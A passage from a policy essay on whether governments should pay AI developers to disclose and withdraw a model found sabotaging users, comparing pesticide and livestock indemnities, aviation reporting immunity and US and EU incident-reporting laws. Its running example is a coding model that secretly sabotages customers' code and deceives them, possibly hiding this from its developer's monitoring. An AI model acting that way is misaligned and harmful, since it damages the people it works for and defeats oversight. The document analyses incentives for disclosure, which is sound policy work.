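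- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The coding model might meet none of these conditions. It deceived the company's customers, but the last condition is about deceiving the developer. If it also hid the sabotage from the company's monitoring, the company would still have to decide whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. Sabotage that cost customers $200 million and injured nobody could easily fall outside both laws.

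The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including those that cause serious harm to health, property or the environment. Sabotaged code could qualify if it caused enough damage, but deception alone might not.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Maximum penalty | Protection for employees who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Yes |
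| RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the final version |
| EU AI Act, in force for general-purpose models | Without undue delay | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under EU whistleblower rules |

The Californian penalty comes from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and New York's starting date from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American penalties would hardly affect the developer's decision. At a 30 percent chance of exposure, a $1 million fine would reduce the average value of silence by $300,000, from $30 million to $29.7 million. The European fine could matter much more. If the developer had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine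 would be $300 million, which would reduce the average value of silence to −$60 million if the law covered the incident.

California and New York both keep incident reports out of public records, which gives the developer's reputation some protection but protects the developer less against other regulators. California lets officials pass reports to the federal government, and New York's AI office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general, who can sue for penalties. The RAISE Act gives customers no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact.

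Congress has considered a national duty to report AI incidents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted in June, would require some developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. PYMNTS reported that a broader draft released the same month, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had a similar requirement. A duty to report does not reduce a developer's losses from disclosure.

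### The pesticide indemnity

American law once gave makers of dangerous pesticides much of what an AI indemnity would give developers. A company can sell a pesticide in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. From 1972, if the EPA suspended and then cancelled a registration, it had to compensate anyone who still owned the product. According to the EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988), the payments went to farmers, dealers and manufacturers, up to the cost of the pesticide. The EPA also had to dispose of the stock at its own expense if the owner asked.

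The scheme became expensive in the 1980s. Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, a lawyer for the pesticide industry and one for the EPA, give these figures:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation claims for two pesticides, 2,4,5-T/silvex and EDB | More than $30 million |
| Expected compensation for a third, dinoseb | Up to $40 million |
| Estimated disposal of all three | More than $195 million |
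| Annual budget of the EPA's pesticide programme | About $60 million |

Claims for the first two pesticides equalled half a year's budget, and disposal costs equalled more than three years' budget. The government eventually paid most of the claims from other funds, but disposal still drew on money meant for safety reviews. Congressman Mike Synar complained that spending on EDB was delaying the suspension of other unsafe pesticides. He also asked why taxpayers were paying the makers of hazardous products "when we do not do so for any other industry".

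In 1988 Congress ended automatic payment for everyone except end users such as farmers. Their payments now come from the Judgment Fund, which the Treasury uses to pay claims against the government. Manufacturers receive nothing unless Congress votes money for them. Sellers must refund dealers for banned stock unless they gave written notice at the time of sale that they would not. Ferguson and Gray describe the motives for the change as saving public money, ending a benefit other industries lacked, and removing a possible reason for the EPA to avoid banning pesticides.

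Nobody knows whether the old rule made the EPA more reluctant to act. Kuchler and Hamm raise the same concern about any regulator that must pay the industry it regulates, but say that the effect on emergency suspensions is unknown. Later events give little support to the idea that compensation was the main obstacle. If cost had been holding the agency back, suspensions should have become more common after 1988, but the emergency suspension of the weedkiller Dacthal in August 2024 was the agency's first of this kind in almost 40 years (EPA 2024).

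The long gap has other possible explanations. The 1988 law also sped up safety reviews, and Ferguson and Gray expected manufacturers to abandon perhaps a third of registered products, which would leave fewer to suspend. *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), a report for ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, attributed the EPA's reluctance to cancel registrations to lengthy hearings.

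The scheme is a better precedent for paying after a ban than for encouraging disclosure. Owners qualified because the EPA had banned their pesticides, whether or not they had given the agency any information. The EPA did, however, use compensation claims to find out where people were storing banned pesticides, which the law did not otherwise require holders to report until 1988. The Texas Observer (1997) reports that Congressman Kika de la Garza defended the payments as an environmental programme, arguing that the government ought to buy up banned products.

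The current statute, in GovInfo's *Indemnities*, also denies general compensation to a manufacturer that knew facts showing its product did not qualify for registration and kept producing it without promptly telling the EPA. An AI indemnity would need a similar rule.

### What would trigger payment

Farmers generally need an official diagnosis or a cull order to be paid. Without a similar requirement, AI developers could claim to have found sabotage in models they were about to retire, much as poultry farmers hand over worn-out hens. A government laboratory or an approved outside tester would have to reproduce the behaviour or find it in the developer's records. An agency would then order the model's withdrawal, which would entitle the developer to payment.

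The definition of a critical safety incident would be too narrow as a trigger, because it leaves out most deception of users. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more widely, as events that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have. That definition would cover the coding model even if its faults had not yet caused a breakdown. But it would also cover many ordinary errors, and a government could hardly buy out every model that makes them. Payment would therefore have to depend on evidence of a pattern serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

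A developer may suspect sabotage without being sure of it. The faults could be honest mistakes, and the model might misbehave too rarely for testers to reproduce the behavior. Paying the full value on suspicion alone would invite false claims. The government could spend less by offering a free, confidential test, like the one that brought in samples from 156 Dutch pig farms in 2006. It could also pay for suspending the model for a few days while the testers worked.

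To be paid, the developer should also have to tell affected customers which of their files the model had worked on. Otherwise the state could pay for the withdrawal while the sabotaged code stayed in use.

### Valuing a withdrawn model

Officials can value a cow from the sale prices of similar cows. This is harder to do for an AI model, because developers usually sell access to a model instead of the model itself, and no two leading models are alike. If the coding model cost $600 million to train and has three months left of a 12-month commercial life, its estimated value depends heavily on the valuation method.

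| Method | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Full cost of training | 600 |
| Cost of training, reduced for age | 150 |
| Earnings lost until the replacement | 300 |
| Earnings lost if an older model can earn $60 million a month instead | 120 |

Compensation based on full training cost would pay the most to developers that had spent the most on a faulty model, and would ignore the model's age. Lost earnings are closer to what the developer gives up by disclosing, so they suit the reporting condition better. Officials should deduct whatever the developer can earn from an older model. They should use audited earnings from before the discovery, for the same reason that livestock schemes use prices from before an outbreak. They should pay once for each model, not for each copy, because copying a model costs almost nothing.

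Pesticide owners receive the lower of the product's cost and its fair market value. For Dacthal, the EPA would not pay for transport, lost crops or any other associated cost. A similar limit for AI would exclude lost customers and reputation, which are hard to verify. It would also leave the coding company with at least $150 million in uncompensated losses, even if the company had full legal protection.

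Developers could instead declare each model's value in advance and pay a levy on it, which would give them a reason not to exaggerate. The levy would have to be fairly high to deter them. If 5 percent of models led to a claim each year and the fund paid 75 percent of the declared value, every extra $100 million declared would raise the average annual payout by $3.75 million. A 1 percent levy would cost only $1 million, so developers would still gain by exaggerating, and officials would still need to audit the declared values.

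### Who pays, and how quickly

The agency that orders withdrawals should not have to pay for them. One reason is the EPA's experience, and another is that Chinese counties avoided confirming African swine fever when they owed part of the compensation. A separate public fund such as the Judgment Fund would remove the direct conflict of interest, although taxpayers would still bear the cost.

An industry levy would move the cost to developers. New York plans to charge large developers for the running costs of its AI office, but the charge does not fund compensation. In an industry with few firms, each would pay a large share of any compensation, including the firm that received it. If five equal developers shared the cost of a $225 million payment, the one that disclosed would contribute $45 million and gain only $180 million, or 60 percent of its model's value. The other four would each pay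 $45 million for a competitor's failure, which would give them equally strong reasons to press for better testing across the industry and to dispute the claim.

They might still gain from the arrangement. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said that without good safety statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

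Quick payment matters less to a large developer than to a smallholder. At 10 percent annual interest, a six-month wait reduces the value of a $225 million payment by about $11 million. Doubt about eligibility would reduce it far more, to about $112 million if the developer thought it had an even chance of being paid. The government would therefore need to publish the terms before any incident and decide eligibility within days of a report. A small developer with little cash would also need an advance.

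### Deployers, researchers and employees

Deployers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, may notice sabotage before the model's developer does. Suppose a payroll company has paid $1 million in advance for the coding model and would lose $5 million in sales while it rebuilt its product. Compensation on pesticide terms would cover at most the $1 million, or 17 percent of its $6 million loss. The company might prefer to switch to another model and tell nobody. Paying part of the cost of switching would give it more reason to report.

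Deployers could also get refunds from developers. Ferguson and Gray expected pesticide sellers to offer refunds for banned products because customers would demand them. AI customers might demand similar terms, but refunds would make disclosure more expensive for the developer unless the indemnity covered them.

Outside researchers have no product to lose, so compensation for a withdrawn model would give them nothing. They would need legal permission to test the model and perhaps a reward for finding the sabotage, like the one China offered people who reported hidden swine fever. Officials could exclude anyone who had helped cause the fault.

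Employees are probably the most likely to know about a hidden discovery. They may fear losing their jobs, or that their shares would fall in value after a disclosure. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final law.

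Protecting employees also gives the developer more reason to disclose, because it makes exposure more likely. In the example, raising the chance of exposure from 30 to 42 percent would be enough to make disclosure worthwhile with a 75 percent payment and protection from penalties only, so the sabotaged customers would keep their right to damages.

### Immunity instead of cash

Aviation offers a precedent for encouraging reports without payment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing the reports. Under the FAA's circular on the *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a person who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within 10 days can avoid a fine or licence suspension, though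 the FAA can still record the violation. The protection excludes crimes, accidents and people with a recent violation.

This system costs far less than buying a product from its owner, but it protects people from a much smaller loss. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong height keeps the aircraft and the job, whereas the coding company would lose its model even with immunity. NASA's system also does not protect people who report accidents, and sabotage that had already caused serious damage would look more like an accident than a near miss. Similar immunity might work better for faults that a developer could correct without withdrawing the model.

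Several recent proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for openness. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill as requiring transparency in return for limited liability. The U.S. Senate bill offers immunity from civil liability for certain AI errors and defines the technical documents developers would publish. In Illinois, a bill backed by OpenAI would limit liability for critical harms if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

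These bills mainly reward developers for publishing documents about their models, not for reporting particular failures. The Illinois bill might indirectly encourage the coding company to disclose, because a court could call it reckless for the company to keep selling a model it knew was sabotaging customers. But the bill defines critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or the development of weapons of mass destruction, so most sabotage would not qualify.

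A policy paper by AI-4-H (2026) comes closer to the aviation model. It proposes protecting developers from enforcement over incidents they disclose promptly, except those involving gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing. It also proposes requiring a first report within 72 hours and quarterly reports of near misses.

| Measure | Status | What it offers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide indemnity | Precedent, narrowed in 1988 | Cash up to the product's cost | A suspended and cancelled product |
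| NASA's reporting system | Precedent, in use | No FAA fine or suspension | A prompt report of an accidental violation |
| RISE Act | Proposal in the US Senate | Immunity for certain errors | Published technical documents |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposal in a state legislature | Limited liability for critical harms | Published safety reports, and no intent or recklessness |
| AI-4-H safe harbour | Proposal in a policy paper | No enforcement action | Prompt disclosure, and no gross negligence or intent |
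| Payment for a withdrawn AI model | Inference from livestock and pesticides | Part of the lost earnings | Disclosure, verification and withdrawal |

Insurance could pay customers some of the damages they would lose if developers had immunity. Ge and Zhu modelled a policy that pays for harm to other people, so it would not replace the developer's own lost earnings. But an insurer could require prompt disclosure as a condition of cover, which would give the developer another reason to report.

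### Payment without rewarding carelessness

An indemnity would reduce what a faulty AI model costs its developer, so it could lead developers to test less. Compensation for culled livestock creates the same moral hazard for farmers. The problem also arises in Ge and Zhu's model, where the insurer sees the losses but not how much effort the company put into preventing them. Their contract can make the company bear part of each loss.

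Suppose extra testing costs the coding company $12 million and cuts the chance of sabotage from 10 to 5 percent. A sound model is worth $300 million over the three months. With no scheme, the company would hide any sabotage and end up with $30 million on average, a loss of $270 million. With a 75 percent payment and full legal protection, it would disclose the sabotage and end up with $75 million, a loss of $225 million.

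| Scheme | Average cost without testing ($ million) | Average cost with testing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| Payment and protection for every developer | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| Payment and protection only for developers that tested | 27.0 | 23.3 |

The unconditional scheme gets companies to disclose failures but makes testing slightly more expensive than not testing. Paying only companies that tested restores the incentive to test. As with American poultry farms, outside auditors should check the tests in advance, looking at how the company ran them as well as at its documents.

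A developer that skipped the tests would still have a strong incentive to hide sabotage, so the government could offer it protection from some penalties but no cash. Payment could also fall with each week between the first internal evidence and the report, and stop for a developer that kept selling the model after confirming the sabotage. Officials would need access to internal records to establish those dates. Repeated claims would justify a lower rate, because a second sabotaging model would be stronger evidence of poor testing than the first.

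### The case against paying wealthy firms

Large developers, a term SB 53 and the RAISE Act use only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, can bear losses that would ruin a farmer. Many people would object to giving such a company $225 million when the customers it harmed might still be waiting for damages. Developers also train their own models and choose when to release them, whereas most farmers did nothing to create the virus that infected their animals.

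The restitution argument for compensation is weak here as well. Unlike a healthy animal, a model that sabotages its users has little legitimate value to lose, and its developer has no obvious claim to the money it would have made by deceiving customers. Synar's objection to paying pesticide manufacturers applies fully here.

The remaining argument for payment is that it could buy information. Suppose the sabotaged code would eventually cost customers $1 billion, but only $500 million if they learned of it now. A $225 million payment that secured disclosure would leave society $275 million better off, however rich the developer was. A legal duty to report would not make payment unnecessary, since many farmers don't report disease even though the law requires it.

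But the argument works only if the developer would otherwise have stayed silent and nothing cheaper would have revealed the sabotage. The same $225 million could pay 500 inspectors $300,000 a year each for 18 months. Inspections and legal protection for employees who report failures would make exposure more likely at every developer, including those that would refuse an indemnity. Governments have barely tried these measures, so it would be premature to start by paying the largest firms.

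The case for paying small deployers is stronger. They did not train the model, they may be the first to see it fail, and losing the model could put them out of business. Congress made a similar distinction in 1988, when it kept automatic compensation for farmers who had bought banned pesticides but ended it for the companies that made them. After the Dacthal ban, the EPA again offered compensation only to end users, and deducted any refund they had received from the manufacturer. The manufacturer had failed for years to submit proper health data, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Bans Pesticide Dacthal in Emergency Order Citing Health Risk*.
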